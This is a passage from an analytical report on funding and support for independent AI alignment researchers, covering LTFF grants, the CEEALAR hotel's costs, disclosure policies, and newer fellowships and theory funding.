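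Slow feedback also makes it harder for researchers to notice that they have chosen a poor question. Daniel Eth, a guest manager at the LTFF, thought the biggest danger for long-term independent researchers was that their work would drift away from the field's real concerns and become almost worthless. He thought Tegan McCaslin, one of the fund's grantees, had avoided this through good judgement. A manager will probably tell an employee when a project has stopped being useful, but a grantee has to decide when to give up on months of their own work.

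Motivation is another common problem. *My trial period as an independent alignment researcher* describes two months on an LTFF grant, with a plan to spend a week or two on each of several open problems. The researcher loved the freedom but found it hard to fight procrastination alone, and warned others that they might feel guilty about taking a day off. Working from a shared office in the second month helped a lot, because colleagues gave quick feedback and forced the researcher to take breaks. But this is one person comparing two months, and the second might have gone better even without the office.

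The same researcher found that coding and running experiments took less time than expected, while deciding what to do next and writing up the results took much longer. People usually learn the last two skills by watching someone good at them and having their own attempts corrected. One forum commenter thought that some people who tackle a new problem alone eventually succeed, but would do so at least ten times faster with the right feedback. Another thought that people could learn most of the technical knowledge through self-study, and that those who fail do so mainly because they lose motivation.

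These accounts are plausible, but they can't separate the effects of isolation from the effects of who ends up isolated. *Some advice on independent research* points out that organizations often want to hire anyone who can do independent research well. If the strongest researchers take those jobs, the people still living on grants will do worse on average, even if working alone does no harm. Funders could test whether it does by offering a weekly meeting with a mentor to a random half of their next 100 stipend holders, then comparing the two groups' work.

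### What the freedom is worth

Working alone can also give researchers less reason to choose fashionable problems, because they have no employer to impress. In 2021 the LTFF gave Alex Flint $80,000 to study optimization, knowledge and agency. Bergal and colleagues report that Oliver Habryka considered Flint's work among the best by independent researchers, because it exposed assumptions that others had built into the field's problems. Habryka worried that researchers would replace the hard problems of alignment with easier ones, which offer quicker progress and more prestige.

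In one forum debate, a participant disputed the common belief that people do worse research when they are independent, and thought most of the best work came from individuals and very small organizations. In this person's view, larger organizations got more reliable output from their staff, but much of it did harm because people who got stuck on hard questions moved into machine learning engineering instead. This is only an opinion, and because it groups individuals with teams of three or four, it is a better argument against large employers than for working alone.

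Freedom from publication pressure matters most when publishing could be dangerous. An anonymous researcher received $17,000 to study weaknesses in new biotechnology, and Linchuan Zhang thought the researcher could work more discreetly than an academic who had to publish. But Zhang and colleagues report that working on such threats alone would have been a major concern if the researcher hadn't been well connected.

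Researchers who leave an employer still have to satisfy a funder. One commenter argued that because a few people control most of the money, researchers have strong incentives to agree with them, even if the funders try not to reward agreement. Habryka supported Alexander Turner despite doubting his research directions, which shows that funders can back people they disagree with, but not how often they do.

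Steven Byrnes got a lot of criticism before he went full-time. His first original ideas turned out to be bad. He blogged about different ones for about a year, then applied to the LTFF, which rejected him but told him exactly what was missing. Someone forwarded the application, and another donor funded him a few months later. Working alone probably suits someone like Byrnes, with an unusual agenda he has already tested in public, much better than it suits a newcomer with a conventional project. *Some advice on independent research* says that most newcomers are almost certainly better off in a structured programme that covers their interests.

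### Who notices when the work is bad?

The main checks on grantees are progress reports, renewal decisions, forum comments, peer review and the write-ups that some funders publish about their grants. A progress report can show that someone has stopped working or changed the project. It is weaker evidence of quality, because the grantee writes it and the reader may not know the subject well.

Renewal decisions are a stronger check because the next grant depends on them. But only five of the 87 people in the 2022–23 count received a second grant during that period, and researchers who don't reapply don't face this check. The manager also needs written work to assess. When Joe Collman applied for a third grant, he had a promising new approach to AI debate, but Adam Gleave couldn't assess it fully because there was no detailed write-up yet.

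Public comments on the forum can catch mistakes within days. But readers choose what to read, and few people can follow mathematics as dense as Vanessa Kosoy's. One older independent researcher warned newcomers that a good new idea might get little interest because some of the forum's regulars preferred particular problems and styles of research. A post may therefore draw no criticism because it is correct or because nobody has read it carefully.

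Peer review gets specialists to read a whole paper, though often only months after the work is finished. The LTFF paid for academic versions of the activation steering work partly so that academics would criticize it. When Zhang wrote about the grant in 2024, the two papers were public, but as far as he knew no conference or journal had formally published them. Reviewers are also better at checking whether a conclusion follows than at judging whether it matters. Turner's power-seeking theorems were sound, but people read too much into them.

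A funder's public write-ups let donors check the funder as much as the grantee. In 2022 Zhang recommended $200,000 for Manifold Markets, a forecasting platform, mainly because its team impressed him. The report by Bergal and colleagues includes his original notes and an addendum from June 2023, in which he wrote that he had become more confused about the grant's value. Most grants in the report got only a line, however. The fund also lets grantees read its write-ups before publication, which probably makes managers more reluctant to criticize them.

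### Grants with no public report

EA Funds made public reports optional for grantees in 2021. Asya Bergal and Jonas Vollmer announced the change in *Public reports are now optional for EA Funds grantees* (abergal and Jonas_, 2021), saying that opting out would very rarely affect an individual's chances of getting a grant. Bergal explained that several people hadn't been applying because they didn't want a public report. Someone might, for example, worry about future job prospects or need money for mental health support.

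In 2022 and early 2023, 52 LTFF grantees (16% of the total) had no public report. Their grants averaged about $27,000, compared with $39,000 for the other grantees, so people weren't mainly opting out of public reports to hide large sums. The share with no public report fell to 9% over the next 11 months, though a larger share appeared anonymously.

Some donors objected. One suggested publishing the total spent on each purpose, such as mental health support, without naming anyone. Bergal liked the idea, but wanted grantees to be able to opt out of even broad categories. Another reader, Larks, argued that the LTFF was especially unsuited to secret grants. A fund with one wealthy donor can tell that donor everything in private, but the LTFF raised money from the public, so hiding a grant from the public meant hiding it from donors too.

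In April 2022 Caleb Parikh, who had just taken over EA Funds, told a worried donor that EA Funds referred private grants to private funders. But between January 2022 and April 2023, its Long-Term Future Fund referred only two grants elsewhere and made 52 with no public report. The 2021 announcement described the policy as covering grants that EA Funds was uncomfortable making privately with donors' money, and Parikh may have meant only those.

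Zhang, who came to doubt anonymous grants, had himself recommended one for $17,000. He thought it might have been the LTFF's best biosecurity grant of the year, but he had relied on advisers more than he wanted to. Donors don't know who the researcher or the advisers were, so they can't check his assessment.

Anonymity seems easy to justify in a case like that, but much harder for an ordinary research stipend. If a researcher produces nothing and the grant was never made public, the next funder may not know to ask about it. Publishing totals by purpose would meet some of the donors' concerns, but the next funder still wouldn't learn about the individual grant.

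Donors probably lost more information when Bergal, in a separate decision, stopped requiring detailed reports on any grants because managers were overwhelmed with applications. Bergal hoped managers would publish reports anyway, but admits in *Reflections on my time on the Long-Term Future Fund* that in hindsight they obviously weren't going to without encouragement. Bergal still thought making more good grants was worth the loss. EA Funds has promised that the LTFF's successor will publish what it funds and why.

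### When the evaluator knows the applicant

The LTFF expected many applicants to have some relationship with its managers. *Request for Feedback* (Habryka, 2020) contains a draft policy on when managers should disclose a relationship and when they should recuse themselves from the vote.

| Relationship with the applicant | Draft rule |
|---|---|
| Close family, or a romantic partner now or within the past year | Disclose and don't vote |
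| Housemate, or a significant former partner from longer ago | May vote, but make the relationship public if the grant goes ahead |
| Close friend, or collaborator on a significant project | Disclose, but may vote |
| Ordinary friend | No need to disclose |

In the draft, "close friend" might mean someone the manager had spent about four hours a month with over the past year. A separate draft policy stopped managers from proposing grants to their own organizations.

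One commenter thought the rules were too lax and that managers shouldn't vote on close friends' applications. Habryka replied that usually only one or two managers knew enough to judge a grant, and that the whole fund couldn't spend more than an hour discussing each one. He argued that if the best-informed manager stepped aside, the grant would often fail. If it didn't, the others would have had to take that manager's word for it, and their votes would only make the decision look independent. Vollmer answered that a recused manager could still provide information, and that the others would then have to investigate more carefully.

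EA Funds later adopted a stricter internal policy on voting. By default, managers would neither discuss nor vote on applications from close friends, housemates or close colleagues, though they could still give information as a referee would. But they no longer had to disclose these conflicts of interest in public reports. The policy gave donors more protection from biased votes but made any remaining bias harder for them to see. Parikh described a looser practice, with conflicted managers often joining the discussion but not voting.

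Open Philanthropy required staff who investigated grants to list their relevant relationships, including former employers, mentors and people they had mentored, and to update the list at least once a year. The LTFF's 2020 draft didn't mention mentors, which matters because senior researchers train many of the newcomers to the field.

These rules cover only relationships that someone can declare, so a manager can follow all of them and still trust a friend's recommendation over a stranger's application. Rebecca Kagan, a former LTFF manager, wrote that managers with little time relied heavily on personal networks and other people's impressions, which made applicants they already knew of much more likely to get money.

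The best arrangement would probably combine the two policies. The manager who knows the applicant would give evidence, someone else would decide, and the fund would publish the relationship. This is harder when regrantors decide alone, because they have no colleague to take over the decision. Public disclosure is then the main safeguard, and it offers little protection if the grantee is anonymous.

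### Should evaluators name the failures?

Nuño Sempere reviewed the LTFF's early grants and kept most of his 23 assessments private, though he showed them to some of the people then managing the fund. He thought a public verdict might make researchers who had produced nothing feel bad and lead others to treat them worse, even though most had probably taken a reasonable risk. His judgements were also quick and speculative, and a wrong one could do a lot of harm. This is a strong argument for protecting independent researchers in particular, since their next grant may depend heavily on their reputation.

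But secrecy also has drawbacks. One reader complained that the success rate Sempere reported meant little when nobody could see what he had counted as a failure. Applicants couldn't learn which kinds of plan had gone wrong. The donors who had paid for the grants couldn't read the criticism, though some of the fund's managers in 2021 could.

Asking for consent solves only part of the problem. People are more likely to agree to a good review than a bad one, so publishing only the reviews they agree to would make the grants look better than they were. Sempere published two assessments, both favourable, and sought Vyacheslav Matyuhin's permission for one of them.

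Evaluators could instead publish results for groups of similar grants, such as how many of 100 six-month research stipends led to a paper, to a post that other researchers used, or to no output that anyone could find. With only 23 grants, readers might guess who had failed, but the LTFF made more than 800. Named assessments are easier to defend for large grants to organizations, provided the organization can reply.

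Grantees can also report their own failures. *Some advice on independent research* suggests committing from the start to publish a post, even if it only lists what the researcher tried and says none of it worked. Funders could encourage this by counting an honest account of a failed project in the grantee's favour at renewal.

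## Can shared housing and offices make up for having no employer?

Shared housing can give independent researchers somewhere cheap to live and people to talk to, but not a supervisor, a pension or a visa. The best-documented example is a former hotel in Blackpool, England. Greg Colbourn opened it in 2018 as the EA Hotel, named after effective altruism, a movement that tries to work out how to do the most good. It became a registered charity in 2020 and is now called the Centre for Enabling EA Learning & Research (CEEALAR). Guests get a room, vegan meals and a desk for little or nothing while they study, do research or start a project.

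The hotel originally had space for 14 to 18 people at once. Colbourn renovated the building next door and later donated it, which raised the capacity to about 30. The hotel hosted 60 people in 2023, according to CEEALAR's *Celebrating 2023*. *CEEALAR (EA Hotel) Needs a New Roof* (CEEALAR, Ujvari and EP, 2025), a fundraising appeal, reports that 66 people had stayed in 2025 by November, with about 20 there at a time. That implies an average stay of a little over three months.

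In 2023 CEEALAR estimated that between a third and a half of its guests were working on AI safety at any one time. Its *Our Alumni* page lists 23 guests since January 2023 who agreed to appear, about 11 of whom worked on AI safety in some form. Most of the 11 were learning the subject or helping others learn it. Perhaps three look like independent alignment researchers, working on decision theory, interpretability and machine ethics. If the list is typical, the hotel houses two or three such researchers at a time.

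### What a month costs

CEEALAR's published figures for hosting one person range from about £480 to £1,100 a month. In its early years, the EA Hotel put hospitality at about £80 a week per guest and gave each guest another £30 to live on. In late 2023, *How The Centre for Enabling EA Learning and Research would use additional funding* gave a cost of £12,500 a month for 20 guests, or £625 each.

The charity's filed accounts, in *Centre for Enabling EA Learning & Research*, suggest that £625 was too low. The charity spent £196,162 in the year to October 2023, or about £820 a month for each of 20 guests. Spending fell to £165,577 the next year, but guests filled only 56% of the places, so the cost per guest hardly changed.

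These accounts include no rent. The charity values its first building at £135,000. If the second is worth the same, an annual charge of 5% of their value would add about £60 a month per guest, so the lack of rent explains little of the low cost. CEEALAR now puts its cost at less than £1,100 a month per guest. Its 2026 budget of £270,000, which includes some new programmes, works out at £1,125 a month for each of 20 guests.

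### A hotel short of money

The hotel has repeatedly come within a few months of closing. In 2019 it ran out of money after spending about £5,700 a month instead of the planned £5,000. Colbourn had bought the building next door when it came up for auction, and conceded in the comments on a post by EA Hotel (2019) that the timing wasn't ideal. In late 2023 the SFF, its largest donor, turned it down, which left the hotel with less than four months' money. A large grant arrived the following April. By November 2025 the hotel again had only four months' money left, and its roof was at risk of collapse.

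Its other funders have included the EA Infrastructure Fund, the AI Safety Tactical Opportunities Fund and the FTX Future Fund. After FTX collapsed, the trustees reported the FTX grant to the charity regulator as a serious incident and decided to monitor developments for six years. Someone involved with the hotel for several years wrote that fundraising took up much of the staff's and trustees' time. Guests come to Blackpool partly to escape insecure funding, but their housing still depends on the hotel's ability to raise grants.

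The hotel's finances are now much better. Torben, who took over operations on October 6, 2026, reports that the SFF recommended $885,000 for the hotel in its 2026 round, of which $239,000 depends on the hotel raising matching donations by June 2027. The remaining $646,000 would cover almost two years of the 2026 budget. That $646,000 is also nearly three times what the SFF recommended that year for the two researchers it named, so the hotel has become one of the larger ways SFF money reaches people without an employer.

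The roof is finished too, at a cost of £35,264. But the executive director left in June 2026 and two more staff left in September, so the hotel's record is less useful for predicting how well it will run.

### What guests have produced

CEEALAR's clearest successes are people who used a stay to get into the field. In both 2022 and 2023, some guests went on to MATS, although the annual reports don't include numbers. Bryce, who had run a filmmaking business, won funding to manage Alignment Ecosystem Development, the website project that the LTFF's managers disagreed about. Orthogonal, an alignment research group, launched at the hotel, along with its research agenda. Michele published a forum post on designing an AI that learns human values independently.

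CEEALAR thinks its biggest impact was probably on ML4Good, which runs AI safety bootcamps. The organizers of ML4Good's British branch met at the hotel, and one of them later co-founded the wider organization. By late 2025, ML4Good had a grant to run 18 bootcamps in 18 months. If the organizers would not otherwise have met, their meeting could be worth more than all the research guests have done there, but it is a success in training people rather than in research.

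The hotel's overall estimates are much rougher. In 2023 an operations manager, answering for Colbourn on Manifund, gave estimates for about 200 past guests. At least half still worked on causes that effective altruists favour, and the manager guessed that at least a third of those, or about 33 people, could not have started or continued without the hotel. Roughly ten had what the manager considered high-impact jobs, including an engineer at DeepMind. The manager apologized for the lack of concrete data.

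Guests' own estimates of their productivity gains are hard to believe. The 2025 appeal reports that guests were 106% more productive than they would otherwise have been, but one former guest put the gain at 8 hours a week, or about 20% of an ordinary working week. Guests also stay for free, which gives them good reason to praise the place.

To choose guests for longer stays, a CEEALAR committee scores each applicant's proposed work against giving the cost of the stay to GiveDirectly, a charity that sends cash to very poor people. If there is room, the committee accepts applicants whose work it expects to do at least as much good as the cash, and it raises the bar as the hotel fills up. For a three-month stay costing £2,500, it might have to judge whether studying interpretability would do at least as much good as giving £2,500 to poor families. The answer depends almost entirely on how much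 the committee thinks AI safety matters.

### Why grantmakers hesitated

In 2019 the hotel was in talks with the LTFF and with EA Grants, another programme at the Centre for Effective Altruism. Oliver Habryka thought the hotel was more likely to do net harm than most projects he had recommended, though he didn't expect the harm to be very large. Among other worries, he thought the organizers had been too eager for press coverage, and that whoever speaks to journalists first shapes how the public sees everyone else in the field. Colbourn replied that The Economist had approached the hotel while he was on holiday, and had gone ahead after he asked for more time.

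The EA Grants evaluator declined to cover the hotel's general costs. The evaluator had concerns about its management, its choice of guests, its handling of a staffing issue and the potential for trouble among people living together. Better management might have won the hotel a grant, but it said its funding was too insecure to start hiring a full-time manager.

Other critics asked who would want to live cheaply in Blackpool. The first residents had faced little competition for places, and one commenter thought funders probably wouldn't have chosen many of them. CEEALAR answers that funders reward credentials and a track record, and so miss capable people who have neither. Both the criticism and the reply could be true. Some guests later got into MATS, which has a demanding selection process, but nobody can tell whether they were typical without knowing how many guests applied.

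Screening is still light for short visits. One manager or trustee can approve a stay of up to 30 days, while a longer one requires an interview and a committee decision. CEEALAR argues that it learns much more about people by living alongside them than a funder can from a form, and that it can refuse to extend a stay if the work goes badly. This is its best reply, because a failed month costs about £820, while the LTFF's median six-month stipend was $29,000. But hotel staff can more easily judge whether someone is working hard than whether their mathematics is good.

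That weakness matters because Blackpool is three to four hours by train from London, and further from most experienced alignment researchers. One critic thought guests got much less feedback than they would in a formal programme. The manager at the time replied that each guest had a 15-minute check-in every week, and that people also learn from experience. A weekly check-in may help with motivation, but it can't replace feedback from someone who knows the subject.

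CEEALAR responds to concerns about distance by pointing out that Blackpool is closer to London and Oxford than many of the places its guests come from. In a comment on Long-Term Future Fund's April 2019 report, a former guest said they had met many more effective altruists in six months at the hotel than in the previous six months in the San Francisco Bay Area. That is a good argument for newcomers, who may need contacts of almost any kind, but a researcher with a specialized agenda probably gains more from two people who can follow their reasoning than from many general contacts.

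Funders' doubts have pushed the hotel towards running a programme. In the 2025 appeal it proposed a three-month AI safety fellowship for 10 to 15 people, with mentors and expert talks, partly because funders find a fellowship easier to assess than free housing. One commenter objected that the field already had plenty of fellowships but lacked a place where people could work without constantly performing for funders. MATS's Ryan Kidd offered to help with a version of his programme in Blackpool. Mentors would fix the hotel's main weakness, but filling half its places with fellows would leave less room for people pursuing their own ideas.

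### Blackpool, London and San Francisco

A year at the hotel costs far less than a typical stipend. Pivotal's *9 weeks of mentored AI safety research in London* offers £6,000 to £8,000 for living expenses and £2,000 towards accommodation and travel. The table scales Pivotal's and MATS's funding up to a full year and excludes money for computing.

| Arrangement | Cost per person-year | Other support |
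|---|---|---|
| CEEALAR, 2023–24 accounts | about $13,000 | None; covers room, meals and desk |
| CEEALAR, 2026 budget | about $18,000 | None; includes new programmes |
| Pivotal, London | $61,000–76,000 | Desk and meals |
| MATS, which has hosted people in Berkeley | $60,000 | Housing, meals and travel |
| Average LTFF stipend, 2022–23 | $74,000 | None |

A funder could therefore house four or five people in Blackpool for the price of one average LTFF stipend. CEEALAR has claimed a smaller saving, putting its costs at half those of London or San Francisco, or a third of the cost of funding an independent researcher.

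But a stipend can pay for a pension, a child or a student loan as well as rent, while a guest in Blackpool gets a bed and meals. The hotel's accounts for 2022–23 list only £2,994 in stipends for everyone who stayed. Part of the saving therefore comes from guests going without an income. That is fine for three months for a young person with no debts, but few people could do it for years.

In an early fundraiser, EA Hotel compared the value of a resident with that of a new hire. It divided the expected value of the resident's work by that of the hire's, then did the same for what each would have done otherwise. The same method can compare a resident with a stipend holder. If the stipend holder costs about four times as much to support, the hotel is the better use of money when a resident adds at least a quarter as much value.

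Many guests could probably manage that while they are learning. It is less likely for research if a few exceptional people produce most of the value, since competent forum posts from four guests don't add up to one important theorem. Exceptional people can usually get a stipend or a job, so the hotel would have to find the ones that other funders and employers had missed.

The hotel has a stronger advantage with very small grants. In the comments on the LTFF's April 2019 report, Habryka estimated that each grant cost about $2,000 in overhead, and said the fund had turned down some applicants because they wanted less than its $10,000 minimum. Three months in Blackpool costs about $3,200. A funder can make one grant to the hotel and leave it to select and look after 60 people, most of whom would need too little money to justify assessing them individually. This argument is stronger now than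 in 2019, since the LTFF closed partly because small grants took so much work.

### Offices without bedrooms

A shared office helps someone with no money less than shared housing does, but it may help someone with a stipend more. Pivotal's fellows get desks and meals at the London Initiative for Safe AI (LISA), in the same building as other people in the field. Manifund describes Mox, in San Francisco, as an incubator and community space. Either could give solo researchers the quick feedback and routine they lack, and both are in cities where experienced researchers can easily drop in. Austin Chen of Manifund donated to the hotel but complained that it was too far for people in the Bay Area to visit.

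People still have to be able to afford to live in London or San Francisco to use an office there, though. Office space also doesn't include computing power. Pivotal gives each fellow at least £2,500 for that, but through the fellowship rather than the office. The hotel spent just £575 on software and other IT supplies in 2022–23, so a guest who wanted to run experiments on large models would have needed a separate compute grant, while someone working on decision theory could have managed with a laptop and a whiteboard.

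None of these places gives a foreign researcher the right to stay in the country. Dušan Nešić, who is also a trustee of CEEALAR, proposed a project on Manifund to address this problem. It would offer free or cheap desks in a country outside the European Union with favourable visa rules, especially for Chinese and Russian citizens, and a convenient time zone for working with people elsewhere. This could help a researcher who can't get a British or American visa more than a better desk in London would.

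## How did the rise of experimental work change the path?

In the LTFF's early years, a conceptual researcher needed little more than time, a laptop and a forum account. John Wentworth and Vanessa Kosoy developed their theories mostly by thinking and writing. They reasoned about idealized agents because the advanced AI systems that worried them did not exist yet. Researchers who ran alignment experiments mostly worked at companies and universities. Geoffrey Irving, for example, did important early work at OpenAI and DeepMind on reinforcement learning from human feedback, which trains a model on people's judgements of its answers.

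Language models then gave researchers something to test. Someone who suspects that models hide their abilities can put one in a situation where it might gain by hiding them and see what it does. But a stipend that covers only rent and food doesn't pay for what these experiments require: computing power, software engineering, access to a good enough model and, for most newcomers, advice from someone who has run similar experiments.

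### What an experiment costs

Early experiments could be cheap, like Joshua Clymer's $1,500 project or the short training runs Hoagy Cunningham's team did on one graphics card. Longterm Wiki, a public reference site, lists an LTFF grant that gave Yuxiao Li a $35,000 stipend and $10,000 for computing to do independent interpretability research.

Data can cost more than processors. According to Manifund, a PhD student and an undergraduate received a $190,000 regrant for their project in January 2024. They paid consultants roughly $53 a question to develop 3,600 questions about hazardous knowledge, which they could hardly have afforded on stipends alone. The resulting WMDP benchmark became the standard test for methods meant to remove such knowledge from a model.

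Computing budgets have since grown faster than living costs. For winter 2027, MATS offers technical fellows $6,400 a month for living expenses and up to $16,000 a month, two and a half times as much, for computing. Not every fellow will spend the full amount, but a funder giving an independent researcher the same resources would need to budget far more than the LTFF usually did.

### Fewer grants to beginners

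By late 2024 the Long-Term Future Fund expected to make fewer grants to people just starting out. It planned to favour mid-career professionals and people with some training, such as the MATS fellows who applied to it in large numbers. The fund reasoned that BlueDot Impact and MATS now trained newcomers, and that employers had become more willing to hire junior researchers and teach them on the job. It also admitted that being a grantee could be quite a poor experience, and thought that having mentors and an organization around them probably helped trainees a lot.

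Stipends therefore came later in people's careers. In 2019 a stipend might have paid for someone's first attempt at research, but by 2024 it often paid for the months between a training programme and a job.

The success of earlier grantees had a similar effect in interpretability. When the LTFF raised its bar for this work, it partly credited its own grantees' advances for the field's new popularity. Linchuan Zhang also believed that Anthropic had hired some of the independent researchers the fund had paid to study sparse autoencoders. Researchers who wanted to follow them now faced a higher bar, partly because the LTFF hoped to steer people towards other kinds of safety research.

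Experimental work explains only part of the decline in stipends, because the LTFF was also short of money. In 2024 it estimated that $1 million a year would fund about ten years of work at $100,000 each, including two to five full-time independent researchers. It called this arguably too small for its aims. Its public grants in 2025 totaled $1.2 million.

### Mentored programmes and company fellowships

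Mentored programmes grew as the stipends shrank. MATS began in late 2021 and had 120 fellows and 100 mentors in summer 2026, its largest cohort, according to MATS's *Summer 2026*. MATS then added an autumn cohort, making three a year. Anthropic has had more than 200 fellows since early 2025. OpenAI started a pilot fellowship in September 2026, and Constellation, a research centre in Berkeley, runs a fellowship called Astra.

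The table compares what they offer. The figures for OpenAI come from Particle.news' *OpenAI Launches Paid Safety Fellowship for Independent AI Risk Research*, and those for Astra come from Constellation's *Astra Fellowship*. The monthly figures for Anthropic and OpenAI are based on a stipend of $3,850 a week.

| Programme | Length | Living stipend per month | Computing per month |
|---|---|---|---|
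| MATS, winter 2027 | 12 weeks | $6,400, plus housing and meals | up to $16,000 |
| Astra | 5 months | $8,400 | about $15,000 |
| Anthropic Fellows | 4 months | about $16,700 | about $15,000 |
| OpenAI Safety Fellowship | nearly 5 months | about $16,700 | about $15,000 |

A four-month Anthropic fellowship pays about $67,000, more than twice the LTFF's median six-month stipend. MATS fellows can apply for a 6- to 12-month extension at $7,680 a month, and more than 80% of applicants get one. A stipend to work alone is now usually a worse offer for someone who wants to run experiments and can get into one of these programmes.

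However, many people can't get into these programmes. Competition for places is one obstacle, and Anthropic also requires fellows to live in the United States, Britain or Canada during the programme and have permission to work there. MATS and Astra help with visas. By contrast, the LTFF could pay researchers who stayed in their home country, such as Brazil.

Companies also use fellowships to recruit. Anthropic reports that over 35% of its past fellows later joined the company full-time. Not all future fellows will work on safety. USC Viterbi's *Apply Today* (2026) lists separate tracks for the January 2027 cohort in reinforcement learning and in the performance of machine learning systems, so the total number of Anthropic fellows will become a less reliable guide to how many people do safety research.

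### Who chooses the question?

Fellows usually choose from questions that other people have proposed. In the largest group of MATS projects, dozens of researchers from Anthropic, OpenAI, Redwood Research and elsewhere pitch ideas at the start. Fellows spend about a week trying some out, state their preferences and get a project in the second week. The main mentor then makes the key decisions. Fellows can pitch projects too, but they compete with people who have spent years in the field. Anthropic's own fellows work on experimental questions that fit the company's research priorities.

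This spares fellows the badly chosen questions that often cause people working alone to fail, but it also removes much of what Wentworth valued about independence. The trade is worthwhile for most beginners, but not for the few who arrive with an unusual idea worth pursuing.

Some places remain for theorists. In summer 2026 MATS offered a stream in agent foundations, where an applicant's fit was described as roughly philosophical skill multiplied by mathematical skill. The Alignment Research Center, a small nonprofit, took people who were strong in mathematics to work on explaining how neural networks behave. Most of the other MATS streams were experimental. OpenAI (2026) is especially interested in empirically grounded work and expects each fellow to produce something substantial by the end, such as a paper or dataset, which would be hard for someone trying to find the right definition of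 a goal.

A fellowship at an AI company gives limited access to its models. OpenAI's fellows get credits to use its models but can't access its internal systems. Anthropic's fellows mainly use open models and publicly available services, according to the University of Chicago's *Anthropic Fellows Program*. Much of the fellows' advantage over a person working alone therefore comes from money and mentors, which a funder could supply without running an AI company.

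### Open models, credits and coding agents

Some recent changes have made experiments easier for people outside these programmes. Companies now release capable models with open weights, so anyone can download the models, study their internals and train them further. Thinking Machines, for example, released Inkling and Inkling-Small in 2026. In August it began offering up to $50,000 in credits for safety research on open-weight models using Tinker, its model-training service.

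Thinking Machines' *Announcing Safety Research Grants* (2026) suggests several experiments that one person could plausibly run. For example, a researcher could train a model to find and repair security flaws, then measure whether it becomes equally good at exploiting them. Another could train a model on a narrow set of bad examples and see how far the misbehaviour spreads. Both experiments require the ability to retrain a model, but not access to a company's secret systems.

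At Astra's rate of about $15,000 a month, $50,000 would cover a little over three months of computing. But researchers can't spend credits on living expenses, and the credits tie them to one company's service. Credits are most useful to people who already have a job, a university place or a stipend, so they complement the old grants rather than replace them.

Coding agents, AI systems that write and run software with little supervision, may help people working alone even more. Resolution, a new alignment nonprofit that Irving helped found, argued in June 2026 that the agents' rapid improvement since late 2025 had made automated experiments feasible. It took several people to write the software and run the tests for the 2023 activation steering paper. One person with an agent could now plausibly do much of that work.

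Agents are less help in deciding which experiment to run. Resolution pointed out that people learn this skill through long experience and close mentorship, and judged that models were not yet as good at it as the best human researchers. Models have improved quickly since then, so the gap has probably narrowed. For now, a newcomer with poor judgement and a good agent can finish ten badly chosen experiments in the time one used to take. Their mistakes may also be harder to notice, because nobody else has read the code.

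Agents don't necessarily help individuals catch up with large organizations. Resolution expects most of its own impact to come from automation on a scale that small groups can't afford. It also warned that AI companies might withhold their best models from the public for long periods and share them only with organizations that had invested heavily in security. An independent researcher could then run far more experiments than in 2022 and still be further behind the leading groups.

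### Has output risen?

Public data don't show whether people without an employer or programme now produce more research, because the available counts cover the programmes' own participants. Over 65% of Anthropic's fellows have published work from their fellowship, for example, but most of them had a mentor, a computing budget and a question to start from.

MATS's totals show no obvious jump in papers per person from coding agents. When it recruited for summer 2026, MATS counted more than 160 papers from over 500 researchers. When it recruited for winter 2027, it counted more than 215 papers from 631 alumni. Both work out to about a third of a paper per person. This is weak evidence because these are running totals since 2021 and papers take months to appear, so a real increase among recent fellows would barely show yet.

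A better test would count the alignment papers published each year by authors who list no institution, then check how those authors supported themselves. It would also need to measure quality, for example by whether other researchers had used the results. AI agents make it easy both to run experiments and to write papers, so a rise in the number of papers alone would mean little.

### The Alignment Project

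Conceptual researchers have gained less from computing credits, but large funders have started to pay for theory. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) launched the Alignment Project in July 2025 with over £15 million from governments, companies and charities. The project sought proposals in areas that AISI thought the field underrated. Its funding had reached £27 million by February 20, 2026, when the British government published *OpenAI and Microsoft join UK's international coalition to safeguard AI development*.

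OpenAI supplied $7.5 million of this, or about a fifth. Its *Advancing independent research on AI alignment* argues that AI companies are best placed to do work that needs frontier models and a lot of computing, but have no such advantage in many other kinds of research. OpenAI wanted outsiders to explore conceptual ideas that would still matter if today's dominant methods stopped working. Wentworth had made a similar case for independence in 2021, but OpenAI used "independent" to mean independent of AI companies, so a professor with a large laboratory qualifies.

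Most of the competition came from institutions. UK AISI's *Funding 60 projects to advance AI alignment research* reports more than 800 applications from 466 institutions. AISI shortlisted 101 applications and funded 60. The average award would be about £450,000. The three projects AISI described were one at LawZero, the nonprofit founded by the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, one led by economists at Yale and MIT, and one by two Stanford researchers who want to make the results of AI training more predictable.

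UK AISI's *The Alignment Project Clarification Questions* (2025) confirmed that independent researchers could apply, usually with a sponsoring organization to manage the money, but the rules were awkward for them. A lead applicant needed an employment contract with a host organization for the length of the grant. AISI normally paid monthly in arrears, after progress reports, so a researcher without savings would have needed the host to pay them in the meantime. AISI also warned career changers that they were less likely to succeed without evidence of good work in the field, and it did not pay for training.

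In return, researchers got more help than an LTFF stipend provided. An AISI expert worked with shortlisted applicants for about three weeks to improve their proposals. Successful applicants could typically expect monthly calls, which might have been as valuable as some of the money to a theorist working alone.

This route has closed, at least for now. In February, UK AISI promised another round for summer 2026, but *The Alignment Project* now calls a similar programme in 2026 unlikely and mentions further academic grants instead. AISI gives no reason. The change may be related to Resolution, whose founders include Irving and two other members of the AISI team that ran the project.

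### Resolution and its $160 million

Resolution brings that team together with Timaeus, the research group that Manifund's donors helped to start. Resolution plans to have the equivalent of 40 to 80 full-time staff within two years, many of them in Berkeley. Pirate Wires' *Resolution Lands $160M Commitment* (2026) quotes Coefficient Giving's chief executive, Alexander Berger, calling the $160 million grant the funder's biggest yet for technical AI safety. The grant is more than four times what the LTFF granted in its lifetime. But only $108 million is guaranteed, and the other $52 million depends on hiring and computing needs, according to Resolution's *Announcing our $160M grant from Coefficient Giving*. The grant process took six weeks from the first conversation.

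Resolution wants stronger reasons to believe that a system that behaves well in training will also behave well elsewhere. For example, it hopes to prove that certain training methods would, with enough training, make unsafe behaviour tolerably rare, under assumptions that real neural networks may only roughly satisfy. Its researchers would then try to bring real training closer to those assumptions and test the results. Its areas of interest include learning theory, game theory and agent foundations, which independent theorists have often studied on stipends.

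Resolution's founders argue that theorists should work in the same building because a partial result in one area can fill a gap in another. For example, theorists might use game theory to show that two AI systems debating before a judge would behave safely once they had settled into stable strategies, and learning theory to determine whether training could lead the systems to those strategies. If separate groups exchange ideas only every six months and superintelligence arrives within a few years, they will have few chances to make such connections. This is a serious argument against leaving theorists to work in isolation, though it depends on those short timelines and on Resolution having chosen useful areas to combine.

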